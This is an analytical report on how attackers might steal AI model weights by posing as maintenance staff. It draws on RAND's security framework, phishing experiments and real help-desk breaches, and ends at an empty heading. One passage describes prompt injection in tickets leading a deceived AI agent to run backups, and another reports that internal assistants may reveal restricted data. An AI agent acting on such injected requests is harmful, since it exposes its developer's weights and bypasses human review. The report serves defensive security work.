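# False maintenance requests and the theft of AI model weights: the risk and the defences

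## What model weights are and why maintenance gives access to them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the model's output fits a very large body of data. A large language model such as GPT-4 consists of the files that store the weights and a much shorter description of how the numbers connect, called the architecture. Anyone who has both, and suitable hardware, can run the model without its developer.

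Companies that sell access to their most capable models usually keep the weights secret. Attackers can try to steal them by exploiting a software flaw, bribing an employee, or asking for access while posing as maintenance staff. Maintenance staff have to back up the weight files, move them to new machines and repair the systems that hold them, so an attacker who passes for one of them may not need to get past any security controls.

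Stolen weights are valuable because training a model costs far more than running it, and a thief pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which is a small obstacle because many employees need to know it and the structure of the weights may reveal it.

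A thief needs to copy the weights only once to have the whole model. The developer cannot revoke a stolen copy the way it can change a stolen password, because the file works without any contact with the developer. The account bans, usage monitoring and filters that restrain ordinary customers run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to a stolen copy. The thief can also train the model further, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

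The company also cannot get stolen weights back. Digital copies are exact and easy to make, so a thief can make a second one before anybody notices the first, and no court order or technical measure can prove that the last copy is gone. RAND points out that once a model's weights are public, guarding any particular copy has no further value. The company may later identify the culprit and close the gap, but it cannot undo the loss, so the most important controls are those that act before the data leaves.

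The size of the weights gives the defender one natural advantage. The weights of a frontier model (one at or beyond the best of its time) run to terabytes, and RAND expects this to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Maintenance weakens that advantage, because a transfer of several terabytes that would look strange on most days looks normal during a migration.

### The life of a weight file

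Copies of a model accumulate before its training is finished. A large training run uses thousands of processors for weeks or months, and some of them fail. The training software therefore saves the model's state at intervals, so that the run can resume from the last save, or checkpoint, instead of starting over. A late checkpoint is nearly the finished model. The training program and the scheduler that restarts failed jobs both have to read and write these files. The engineers who supervise the run and replace broken machines often need access too.

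Researchers then adapt, test and compress the trained model, and each of those jobs can produce another full set of weights. RAND warns about the old checkpoints, local copies kept by research teams, and forgotten temporary copies that this work leaves behind. The security team may not know that they exist.

Storage maintenance gives a different group of people access to the weights. Backup software reads everything it protects, on a schedule and usually through an account with wide permissions. Administrators move data when a storage system reaches the end of its life or the company changes data centres. A backup of the weights is an exact copy, so it is worth as much to a thief as the original, and it often gets less attention. RAND gives the example of Uber, which kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment outside its production systems, where attackers found them. A neglected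 backup of a model would be vulnerable in the same way.

To answer users, the company must load the weights into the memory of serving machines, often many machines in several places. Deployment software distributes each new version, and other programs start extra machines when demand rises or replace those that stop responding. On-call engineers can usually intervene manually. Customers expect the service to be online at all hours, which limits how far the company can isolate these machines from outside networks.

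Most of this work does not require unrestricted read access to the full file. For example, a narrow software interface can return the model's answer to a user's question without letting the caller copy the weights. RAND considers such interfaces one reason weights are easier to protect than other secrets of an AI company. Backup, migration and deployment to a new site are exceptions because they require copying the file.

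Some of the people who maintain these systems work outside the company. A developer that rents its computing power depends on the cloud provider's technicians and administrators. Some developers also let another organisation run the model on its own premises, with its own backup routine and contractors. RAND mentions smaller suppliers that may have access to sensitive systems too, including outside security services, firms that manage cloud spending and specialists who help to configure servers.

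Emergency access applies at all these stages. Experts interviewed by RAND said that even where a company has several layers of access control and encryption, some people may hold "break glass" rights, such as access to every relevant encryption key, for emergencies or for administrative and legal purposes. These rights particularly worried RAND's researchers because such access bypasses so many defences at once and some of the departments that hold it have little technical expertise.

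### Why upkeep makes a good pretext

Social engineering means getting access by deceiving a person instead of breaking a technical barrier. A pretext is the false identity or reason that makes an attacker's request look legitimate. A maintenance pretext presents the request as upkeep, such as an upgrade, repair, backup or migration.

False maintenance requests suit the theft of model weights unusually well. Any company that runs large computer systems gets requests to copy data or adjust permissions every week, and most are genuine, so the people who handle them learn to be helpful and quick. These administrators already have the necessary privileges, so an attacker who persuades one to carry out a transfer doesn't need the administrator's password. Maintenance also explains activity that would otherwise look odd, even on the premises. RAND recounts how attackers posing as overnight janitors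 at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London installed keyloggers, which record what people type, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

Urgency adds to the risk. A stalled training run or a service outage costs money by the hour, and the normal approval process may have failed too. Systems that require several people to approve a change commonly have a second route for urgent cases, and RAND lists such routes among the ways around a company's main defences. It also warns that an attacker might cause the disruption, expecting the organisation to relax its isolation rules in the rush to repair it. At the highest level of protection, RAND puts security above availability, so nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. Few commercial companies would accept that rule lightly, since it means longer outages.

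An attacker with a believable story may still fail to get the weights. The person deceived may not be authorised to move the files alone, the network may block transfers to the attacker's destination, and transferring terabytes takes time, during which somebody can stop it. How far the attacker gets depends on what one mistaken approval allows.

The risk also depends on who receives the request. An employee knows the company's projects and can ask a colleague whether a migration is under way, though an employee in a hurry may not bother. A supplier's staff know less about the developer and its people, and they work under their own employer's controls. The breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, shows how much a supplier's security can matter. Attackers entered the agency's systems with a credential stolen from a subcontractor, and RAND says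 the breach affected tens of millions of background-check records.

AI agents are the newest recipients of false maintenance requests. An AI agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by running commands, moving files or changing accounts. It may take its tasks from tickets, messages and documents. An attacker who can write in one of these may insert text that the agent treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. A deceived agent with permission to run backups is in much the same position as a deceived administrator, except that it may finish the job before anyone has reviewed it.

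### Attackers, attack routes and security levels

RAND's 2024 study supplied the vocabulary for much of the later work on weight security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and compiled 38 attack vectors, which are distinct methods that could help an attacker steal the weights. They looked for evidence that each method had worked against real systems. Where they found no public evidence, they relied on expert testimony or, for some newer methods, on a majority view that the attack was likely to happen in the future.

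The vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through the supply chain
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Social engineering is in the second category, along with password cracking and the use of exposed credentials. RAND describes it as cheap and low-risk for the attacker, and notes that slightly more advanced versions defeat the most common forms of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

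That placement fits an attacker who wants a login. It fits a maintenance pretext less well, because the login's rightful holder may be the one who moves the data. Such a request may involve a forgotten backup, an emergency route, a supplier or a visiting technician. RAND lists each of these under a different heading, so anyone using the list to assess this risk has to consult several of them. The list also excludes prompt injection that does not lead to code execution, because RAND considered it less likely to play a part in weight theft. That exclusion was reasonable in 2024, but it is harder to defend for a company whose agents can already copy files with their ordinary tools.

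The study sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 should also meet the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Matching level | Some of the protections it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Least privilege (only the access a task needs), multifactor authentication, access logs |
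| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, hardware security keys |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3 | Approval by several people, interfaces that hinder copying, an insider-threat programme |
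| OC4: standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | A completely isolated network, no alternative route to the keys |

The step from SL2 to SL3 is the important one for false maintenance requests. An insider is anyone with legitimate access, whether malicious, coerced or deceived. RAND does not include insiders among the threats that SL2 should withstand, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is the first level designed to address them, and RAND says the same measures reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders. A company at SL2 may therefore be well defended against stolen passwords but still depend on one administrator's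 judgement about a plausible request.

The experts disagreed over two relevant controls. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them is cut drastically, perhaps to a few dozen or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed over limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, but critics thought they were ineffective and harmed that work. RAND did not settle either dispute.

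Its feasibility scores run from 1 to 5 and estimate the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attack counts as successful if it helps the attacker towards the weights, even when several obstacles remain. A high score for social engineering would therefore mean that deception often gets an attacker part of the way, not that weights are often stolen.

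The framework dates from 2024, when RAND judged that no company could reach SL5. Others have since produced a draft standard for that level. RAND's own main extension, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same attacker classes to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, and does not change the levels for weights. It draws on 20 experts and lists 44 attack vectors. The experts rated social engineering as feasible even for the amateurs of OC1.

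That rating does not apply to weights, because several terabytes cannot leak in a short conversation the way a valuable technique can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report that security practitioners at frontier companies are increasingly worried that internal AI tools, such as coding assistants with broad access, might reveal restricted information to users who are not authorised to see it. Such an assistant can let users get around the company's permissions even when nobody has tampered with it.

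### Known thefts and leaks

Few thefts of frontier model weights are publicly known. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports on Meta's language model in March 2023 and on a model from the French developer Mistral in January 2024. RAND does not include either case among its examples of social engineering.

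Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, described how outsiders reportedly gained unauthorised access to a model that Anthropic had billed as too dangerous to release. The reported event was access to the model, not possession of its weights, despite the word "leaked" in the headline. The outsiders reportedly guessed where the model was located, which required no false request to anyone.

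In September, three US security agencies said that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The firms used distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Distillation can reproduce part of the weights' value without copying the weights, so controls on backups and migrations would not have prevented it.

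A criminal case at OpenAI involves an alleged insider, but the allegation concerns conversations, not model weights. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors accuse a former engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology. The charge is unproven, and *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January.

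News searches found no confirmed theft of frontier weights in 2026, and no case from any year in which an attacker obtained them through a false maintenance request. The searches covered September to December 2026 less fully than the earlier months. Even a complete search could miss thefts, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks known to them had never become public. A company may not know that its weights have been stolen, and one that does know has obvious reasons to keep quiet. Any estimate of the risk therefore has to rest on indirect evidence, beginning with how often people comply with false maintenance requests.

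## How often staff comply with false requests: the experiments

Phishing is deception by email or other messages. Many organisations send their own staff harmless phishing messages to see who clicks the link and to give those people advice. Researchers have used these exercises to measure how often people comply with false requests, and a few have made such requests by telephone or in person. None of the experiments described here involved model weights or an AI company, so their figures are only a starting point for estimating the risk.

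### Simulated phishing at four large employers

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. The data covered 19,789 full-time employees. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that got none, and sent everyone one message a month. The messages used ten stories, or lures. Anyone who clicked the link failed the test.

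Failure rates depended heavily on the subject of the message. A notice from "IT security" about a suspended email account fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a message about the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Three messages about a shared document each fooled about 9%, one about a traffic ticket fooled 18.6%, and one about a change to the dress code fooled 27.7%. The share of staff who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% in the first month to 56% by the eighth. More than half of that 56% clicked only once, so a small group of careless employees can't explain the total.

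Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees for 15 months at a large company whose business includes logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Each participant received eight simulated phishing messages. Participants clicked on 5.7% of these messages. Over the study, 32% of participants clicked at least once, and 25% took at least one "dangerous action", such as entering a password on a fake website.

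The 5.7% average is misleading because two thirds of the participants saw a warning above each simulated message, which made them click much less often. The remaining third clicked on about 10% of their messages.

Two newer papers found similar rates elsewhere. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) sent one message to each of 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm, and 10.4% clicked. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed records from a research university, where staff clicked on 12.5% of the simulated messages they received between 2016 and 2020.

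| Study | Employer | Staff | Messages per person | Share of messages clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Hospital system | 19,789 | Up to 8 | About 13% |
| Lain and colleagues | Large mixed company | 14,733 | 8 | 6% overall, about 10% without warnings |
| Rozema and Davis | Financial technology firm | 12,511 | 1 | 10% |
| Hydari and colleagues | Research university | 19,341 | About 10 | 12% |

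Without warnings, staff at all four employers clicked on roughly one message in ten. The rates are this close partly by luck, since each average depends on the mix of lures. The hospital would have recorded about 2% if it had sent only its account notices, and about 30% if it had sent only its vacation and dress-code messages.

People who click also do not always comply fully. In the part of the ETH Zurich study without warnings, people went on to take a dangerous action for about 8% of the messages. At the university, staff submitted credentials in response to 3% of the messages that asked for them. These figures may slightly overstate successful theft, because the company in the ETH Zurich study did not check whether the passwords were real.

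### Requests by telephone and in person

*Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment closest to a maintenance pretext. Four students telephoned 48 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, claimed that each researcher's computer had a fault, and asked them to install software to repair it. Of the 26 people who did not recall any recent warning about such scams, 12 (46%) complied. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 30% and 65%.

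This is several times the rate for email, but the two rates cover different groups. The telephone rate includes only people who picked up, while email rates also include people who never opened the message. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff opened only about 35% of messages in the campaigns that tracked opening. A live caller probably has a real advantage too, because the person called has to respond at once and the caller can answer doubts.

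The same group also tested face-to-face requests. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their office keys. Bullée later summarised both experiments in *Psychological manipulation*, published by CREST, a British centre for security research. Overall, 40% of the employees installed the software and 59% handed over their keys. In a separate survey of Dutch academics, nobody expected to install software after such a call, and only 3% expected to give a stranger their key. Asking staff how they would react to a false request is therefore a very poor guide to what they would do.

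### What makes a request believable

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale, a method for rating how hard a phishing message is to detect. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to apply it. The rater first counts the message's cues, which are features that may give it away or tempt the reader to comply. There are 23 kinds, such as spelling errors, a disguised link, a generic greeting, time pressure and an imitation of a normal business process. The rater then scores how well the story fits the recipients' jobs, their organisation and current events, which the guide calls premise alignment. The scale rates a message as harder to detect when it has fewer cues and a closer fit.

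The same message can fool one department and not another because it fits the work of only one of them. NIST has published click rates for simulated messages that range from 3.2% to 49.3%, and it stresses the recipient's context as a reason for such differences. A request to move a storage volume would puzzle a nurse, but a storage engineer in the middle of a migration could mistake it for the next task.

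Rozema and Davis describe their study as the first large test of the Phish Scale at a real employer. Click rates were 7.0% for messages they classed as easy, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. However, the hard messages had about as many cues as the easy ones (14 to 18, against 13 to 17) and scored slightly lower for fit on average. The study confirms that some lures work much better than others, but it is weak evidence that the Phish Scale explains why.

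The effects of authority and urgency are harder to assess. Hydari and colleagues conclude from earlier research that both can increase compliance, though the effect varies between groups and workplaces. Both can also arouse suspicion, so the Phish Scale includes them among its cues. The hospital's account-suspension notice claimed to come from the IT security team and threatened a loss of access, yet it was the least successful of the ten lures. Staff may have recognised it because they had seen so many similar messages. The company in the ETH Zurich study planned a message imitating a request from its chief executive, but cancelled it after it caused confusion among staff.

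Urgency may work indirectly, by leaving people less attention for checking requests. Research reviewed by Hydari and colleagues suggests that multitasking and a heavy mental load make people much worse at spotting phishing. An engineer repairing a failed training run in the middle of the night is under that kind of load.

Familiarity more clearly helps the attacker. The University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) reports that a personalised phishing email was 50% more effective than a general one in Bullée's doctoral research. At that ratio, if a general email fooled 10% of staff, a personalised one would fool 15%. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* describes ten experiments on 3,000 people at a university. A falsified caller ID, which makes a call appear to come from another number, significantly increased the share who gave away their Social Security number.

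AI can quickly write messages without spelling mistakes, tailor each one to its recipient and imitate a known person's voice. Rozema and Davis question whether the Phish Scale will remain useful once AI-written messages lack the flaws that it counts. None of the experiments above compared AI-written messages with human-written ones, or a cloned voice with an ordinary caller, so they do not measure how much AI increases compliance. The 50% gain from personalisation may be a rough guide to what an attacker gains by tailoring every message, which now takes very little time. Voice imitation could matter more for maintenance requests, since staff often treat a familiar voice as proof of identity.

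### What the experiments measured about maintenance

Several of the lures resembled routine IT work, and their results varied widely. At the hospital, two notices about a problem with the recipient's account or login each fooled less than 2% of recipients. At the financial technology firm, some messages claimed that the recipient's computer or phone did not comply with company rules. Rozema and Davis do not give click rates for individual messages, but all three lures they list as medium difficulty made this claim, and 8.7% of recipients clicked in the medium group as a whole. Their list covers 18 of the 19 messages, so the medium group may not correspond exactly to the messages that made this claim.

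One message in the ETH Zurich study asked staff to move their email account to a new system. This is a maintenance pretext in the strict sense, but Lain and colleagues give no separate percentage for it. The Twente telephone call, which had a 46% compliance rate, used a repair as its pretext.

At the hospital, a notice about holidays or clothing worked far better than anything about IT, so these results don't support the idea that a maintenance theme is especially persuasive by email. But the recipients were mostly ordinary users, and the attacker wanted a click or a password. None of these experiments asked an administrator to copy, back up or move data as part of the job, so they provide no compliance rate for the kind of request that matters most for model weights.

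### Why a low rate can still be dangerous

An attacker who can approach many people needs only one of them to comply. If each person complies independently with probability p, the chance that all n people refuse is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one complies is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, which is close to the hospital's result for account notices, and the attacker approaches 200 people, that chance is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%.

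The formula assumes that recipients decide independently, which they rarely do. If one recipient reports the message and the security team removes it from every inbox, the others never have to decide. If a message has an obvious flaw, everyone is likely to notice it. Both effects make the true chance lower than 98%. Repeated tests on the same people show a similar gap. In the ETH Zurich study, the average click rate over eight messages was 5.7%. If every click were independent and equally likely, 37% of people would have clicked at least once. The actual figure was 32%, because some employees were more prone to click than others.

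The number of people with access matters as much as the rate at which they comply. Of a company's thousands of employees, perhaps only a few can move the weights. At the same 2% rate, the chance that at least one complies falls to about 45% with 30 people and 18% with ten. This supports the experts in RAND's study who wanted to cut access to a few dozen people or fewer, but 18% is still a high chance when the target is as valuable as a frontier model. If the system also requires a second approver, one person's compliance may not be enough to give the attacker the weights.

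### Training

The hospital trial gives the best estimate of how much training lowers p. Ho and colleagues found that employees who received training after a failed test had an average failure rate 1.7 percentage points below the control group's, making them about 9.5% less likely to fail. In the example of 200 people, a 9.5% reduction in p would lower the chance of at least one success from 98.2% to 97.4%.

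The hospital also required every employee to take a general security course each year. Staff who had just finished it failed about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. There was no comparison group that had never taken the course, so the result shows only that taking it recently made no difference.

Other trials found that training had no benefit or even did harm. In the ETH Zurich study, half the participants saw a training page after a dangerous action, and that half took 27% more dangerous actions than the other. Reading the page was voluntary. Of the survey respondents who remembered seeing it, 43% said it had made them feel safe, so some may have come to trust the company to protect them. At the financial technology firm, 10.5% of trained staff clicked, against 9.8% of untrained staff. The untrained group had only 462 people, so its rate has a margin of error of nearly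 three percentage points, and the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the hospital's.

These results are weak partly because people hardly look at the training material. At the hospital, more than half of the training sessions lasted ten seconds or less, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who started one without finishing it. They may have been more careful to begin with, although those who finished a non-interactive lesson showed no such advantage. *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, a follow-up study led by Lain (2024), found that employees rarely read the lesson and that the tests work mainly as a periodic reminder of the threat.

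The university records suggest that the design of the page matters. Employees there who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of that gap to lasting differences between employees. They estimate that clicking and being sent to the page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, or that clearly told people to report suspicious messages, largely removed this effect. The university did not assign the pages at random, so a controlled trial would have to confirm this.

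The benefits also fade. In the Twente telephone experiment, some staff had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder with a reminder. Of the staff called one week later, 1 of 11 complied. Of those called after two weeks, 6 of 11 did, which is no better than the rate among people without the leaflet. These groups are tiny, and the researchers counted anyone who did not remember the leaflet as part of the group without it, which could make the leaflet look more effective than it was. The earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review mostly measured knowledge, and the gains in those studies disappeared after one to five months.

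### Warnings and staff reports

Warnings on suspicious messages worked far better than training. In the ETH Zurich study, a short warning above the message reduced clicks by 64%, and a detailed one that listed reasons reduced them by 67%. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. But the company put these warnings only on its simulated messages, so employees may have learned that a warning meant an exercise. In normal use, warnings would also appear on some genuine mail and might lose part of their effect. A warning also appears only if software detects something odd, which is less likely when an attacker sends the request from a colleague's hijacked account.

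Reports from staff can stop an attack that has already fooled somebody. The company in the ETH Zurich study added a reporting button to its email program, and employees kept using it throughout the 15 months. About 10% of the reports on simulated messages arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker wrote to 100 employees, the company would receive between 8 and 25 reports, the first probably within five minutes. About 68% of the reported emails were malicious. Software sorted most of the reports, which left the IT department with one or two to handle each day.

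Staff do not always report a message before someone clicks on it. At the financial technology firm, the first report came before the first click for 9 of the 17 messages that were both reported and clicked. In those cases the report typically came about half an hour earlier, so a security team would have to act quickly or automatically to prevent the click. Training made no significant difference to which came first.

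Reporting works much better against mass mailings than against a false maintenance request to one administrator, because nobody else receives the request and can raise the alarm. Victims seldom report it. In the ETH Zurich study, only 6% of those who took a dangerous action and saw no training page afterwards reported the message immediately. At the university, staff who had reported one message reported the next 43% of the time, against 4% for everyone else. Lain and colleagues found that employees reported more when the company confirmed that they had been right, which is an easy way to encourage reporting. Even a late report can help if the model weights are still being transferred.

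### Do the results apply to AI companies?

Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to companies with highly specialised IT workers, such as software firms. Their data suggest that technical staff would help mostly by reporting suspicious messages. Employees who used computers in varied ways every day reported 22% of the simulated messages, about twice the share reported by those who rarely used a computer, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they fell for the messages.

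Security rules and education don't seem to offer much protection by themselves. Regulation requires the financial technology firm to train its staff, and about a tenth of them still clicked. The people who installed software for a stranger at Twente were academic researchers. An AI company's engineers may well be more suspicious than either group, particularly if they know states want to steal their work, but these experiments do not show by how much.

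The attackers would differ too. The company in the ETH Zurich study designed its messages to resemble broad campaigns, and the hospital took its from a commercial library. A criminal group or intelligence service that wanted a frontier model could spend months learning who runs the developer's storage systems and when the next migration is due. A request based on that knowledge would fit the recipient's work far better than a general notice about a password.

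Which experiments are relevant depends on a company's technical controls. Ho and colleagues recommend hardware security keys (physical devices that staff use to prove their identity at login) and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. An AI company that uses both can tolerate many of the mistakes that phishing exercises count, because a password typed into a fake page no longer gives an attacker access. These tools don't help when an administrator logs in properly and then moves the files at the attacker's request. The closest evidence for that case is the Twente telephone experiment, in which people used their own access to do what the caller asked. It involved 48 people at one university, none of whom had model weights to protect.

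## Recorded attacks by callers posing as IT support

Criminals make calls much like the one in the Twente experiment, and several large companies have lost data or money as a result. Some callers pose as technical support and ask an employee to log in somewhere or install a program. Others pose as an employee who has lost access and ask the help desk to restore it. Public records of these attacks often show who took the call, which check was missing and how much the attackers gained from one mistake. They cannot show how often the calls succeed, because companies rarely publish failed attempts.

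### Twitter, 2020

In July 2020, attackers posing as Twitter's IT department telephoned employees about a supposed problem with the virtual private network (VPN), the protected connection that staff used to work from home. An investigation by New York's Department of Financial Services found that the callers got employees to enter their login details on a fake VPN page, CyberScoop reports. Four employees did so, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The attackers compromised 130 Twitter accounts and stole more than $118,000 in bitcoin, according to a summary of the findings by the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck.

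SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials* reports that staff regularly had VPN trouble that required IT support, and that the callers had studied employees' job titles and functions. Because VPN trouble was so common, the callers' story was believable.

The regulator faulted Twitter for adding no significant controls after March 2020 to offset the risks of remote work, and for operating without a chief information security officer since December 2019. Insurance Journal's *Twitter Security Failure Prompts Call for Regulating Internet Giants as Systemic Risks* (2020) reports that the regulator also recommended a dedicated regulator for the largest social media companies. Twitter acknowledged that callers had tricked some of its employees into sharing their credentials.

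### Requests to the help desk

*Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and Canadian, Australian and British agencies, describes a criminal group whose members pose as IT support when calling employees and as employees when calling IT support. The group targets large companies and the outside firms that run their help desks. According to a July 2025 update, members posing as employees persuade help-desk staff to reset a password and move the account's second login factor to a device the group controls, so the caller can log in as the employee.

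Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, alleges that it lost control of its network through a request of this kind in August 2023. The attack disrupted its operations and led to product shortages. In 2025 Clorox sued Cognizant, the IT services company that had run its help desk since 2013, alleging that Cognizant's staff reset passwords for a caller without verifying who it was. According to The Record, Clorox says it had told Cognizant never to reset anyone's credentials without that check. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that the staff allegedly did not ask for details such as an employee number or a manager's name.

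Cognizant rejects Clorox's claim. It says that Clorox hired it for a narrow help-desk service, which it reasonably performed, and it blames Clorox's own security for the damage. Clorox is seeking $380 million, including $49 million for direct repair work, according to CPO Magazine. Clorox has also recovered $100 million from insurers. Early reports linked the attack to Scattered Spider, but SecurityWeek notes that nobody has confirmed this.

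Even if Clorox's account is accurate, a manager's name is poor proof of identity. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider collects personal details from social media, commercial databases and leaks, and calls help desks beforehand to learn what they require for a reset. A help desk that asks for a manager's name could follow its procedure exactly and still give a well-prepared impostor a new password, so the check has to use something the caller can't look up.

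The British retailer Marks and Spencer also lost heavily to an impersonator. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that the attackers got in on 17 April 2025 by posing as a particular person and supplying that person's details, and that the point of entry involved a third party (House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He did not say which check failed or whether the request went to a help desk, so the case is weaker evidence about help desks than press coverage might suggest.

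M&S noticed the intrusion two days later and shut down many of its own systems to contain it. It lost roughly £10 million in profit each week it could not sell online, and estimated the total loss at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. The company had tripled its security staff to 80 over the previous two or three years and had simulated an attack the year before.

Norman explained that about 50,000 people, including contractors, work on the company's systems, and an attacker needs to fool only one. Old, interconnected systems also made it harder to confine the intruder. During the early recovery, M&S let staff work on its systems only from inside a protected data centre, and it has since brought forward the replacement of the old systems. A developer can keep the number of people who can reach its weights far below 50,000, but only if it separates the weights from the systems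 everybody else uses.

### An ordinary tool at Salesforce's customers

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes a campaign in which callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to connect a data-export program to their employer's account on Salesforce, an online service where companies keep customer records. The program was often a modified version of Data Loader, Salesforce's own tool for moving records in bulk. Once an employee had approved it, the attackers could copy the company's records directly. In every case Google observed, the attackers deceived users rather than exploiting a flaw in Salesforce's software. Fortune (2025), citing Google, reports that at least 20 companies in the United States and Europe lost data this way.

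Attackers also breached one of Google's Salesforce databases in June 2025 and retrieved contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses before Google cut off their access.

The companies in these cases had not limited who could approve a new program. Google advises companies to reserve that right for a few trusted administrators, to review each program before connecting it, and to restrict permission for bulk exports. An employee without those rights could not have helped the caller, even if completely deceived.

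How much the attackers took depended on how soon somebody noticed. In one intrusion, the attacker exported customer records in small batches and had about 10% of them when the company detected the theft and revoked access. In another, the attacker started with small tests, then sped up and took entire tables. Losing even a tenth of a customer database is serious, because each record has value by itself. A developer that interrupts a transfer of model weights partway may avoid nearly all the harm, because a tenth of the weights would not give the thief a working model.

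### Odido, 2026

Odido, the largest mobile phone company in the Netherlands, lost personal data on 6.2 million people in February 2026 after someone posing as an IT employee phoned its customer service staff. Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026), which draws on police information, says a first call aroused suspicion and the company warned its staff about possible fraud, but a second call succeeded the next day. IamExpat's *Odido breach*, which draws on a police reconstruction, reports that the customer service employee gave the caller a username, a password and a second login code.

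Odido blocked the account within an hour, but the attackers had already downloaded the data. NL Times' *Odido only noticed theft of 6.2 million people's data when hackers informed them* (2026) gives the chief executive's account of what went wrong. No alarm went off during the download. Later that day Odido and an outside security firm examined the traces, and both concluded that the attackers had taken nothing. The company learned otherwise two days after the attack, when the criminal group ShinyHunters contacted it. Only in early March, after the group had published everything, did Odido discover that the data included business customers. (The chief executive dates the download to 5 February, but Hart van Nederland puts the successful call on the 6th.)

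The second call worked despite a warning the day before, which fits the modest effects of training in the experiments. The larger failure was that a customer service login could expose millions of records in under an hour. A cap on how many records one account could retrieve would have reduced the loss even after the employee believed the caller.

Odido refused to pay a ransom of €1 million. Police took offline several servers that the group was using to distribute the data, according to The Record. The law firm Linklaters reports that two Dutch privacy organisations intend to bring a class action. In May, two regulators were still investigating whether Odido's security had been adequate and whether it had kept customers' data for too long. In September, police arrested a previously convicted hacker, according to *Previously Convicted Dutch Hacker Arrested in ShinyHunters Odido Probe* (Waqas,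 2026), though an arrest does not establish guilt.

The police also broadcast the caller's real voice to ask for help identifying him. *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (Whittaker, 2026), by a security journalist, reports that the top voice-phishing groups do not use AI. Voice cloning may still make such calls easier for less skilled attackers.

### Migrations and backups as the pretext

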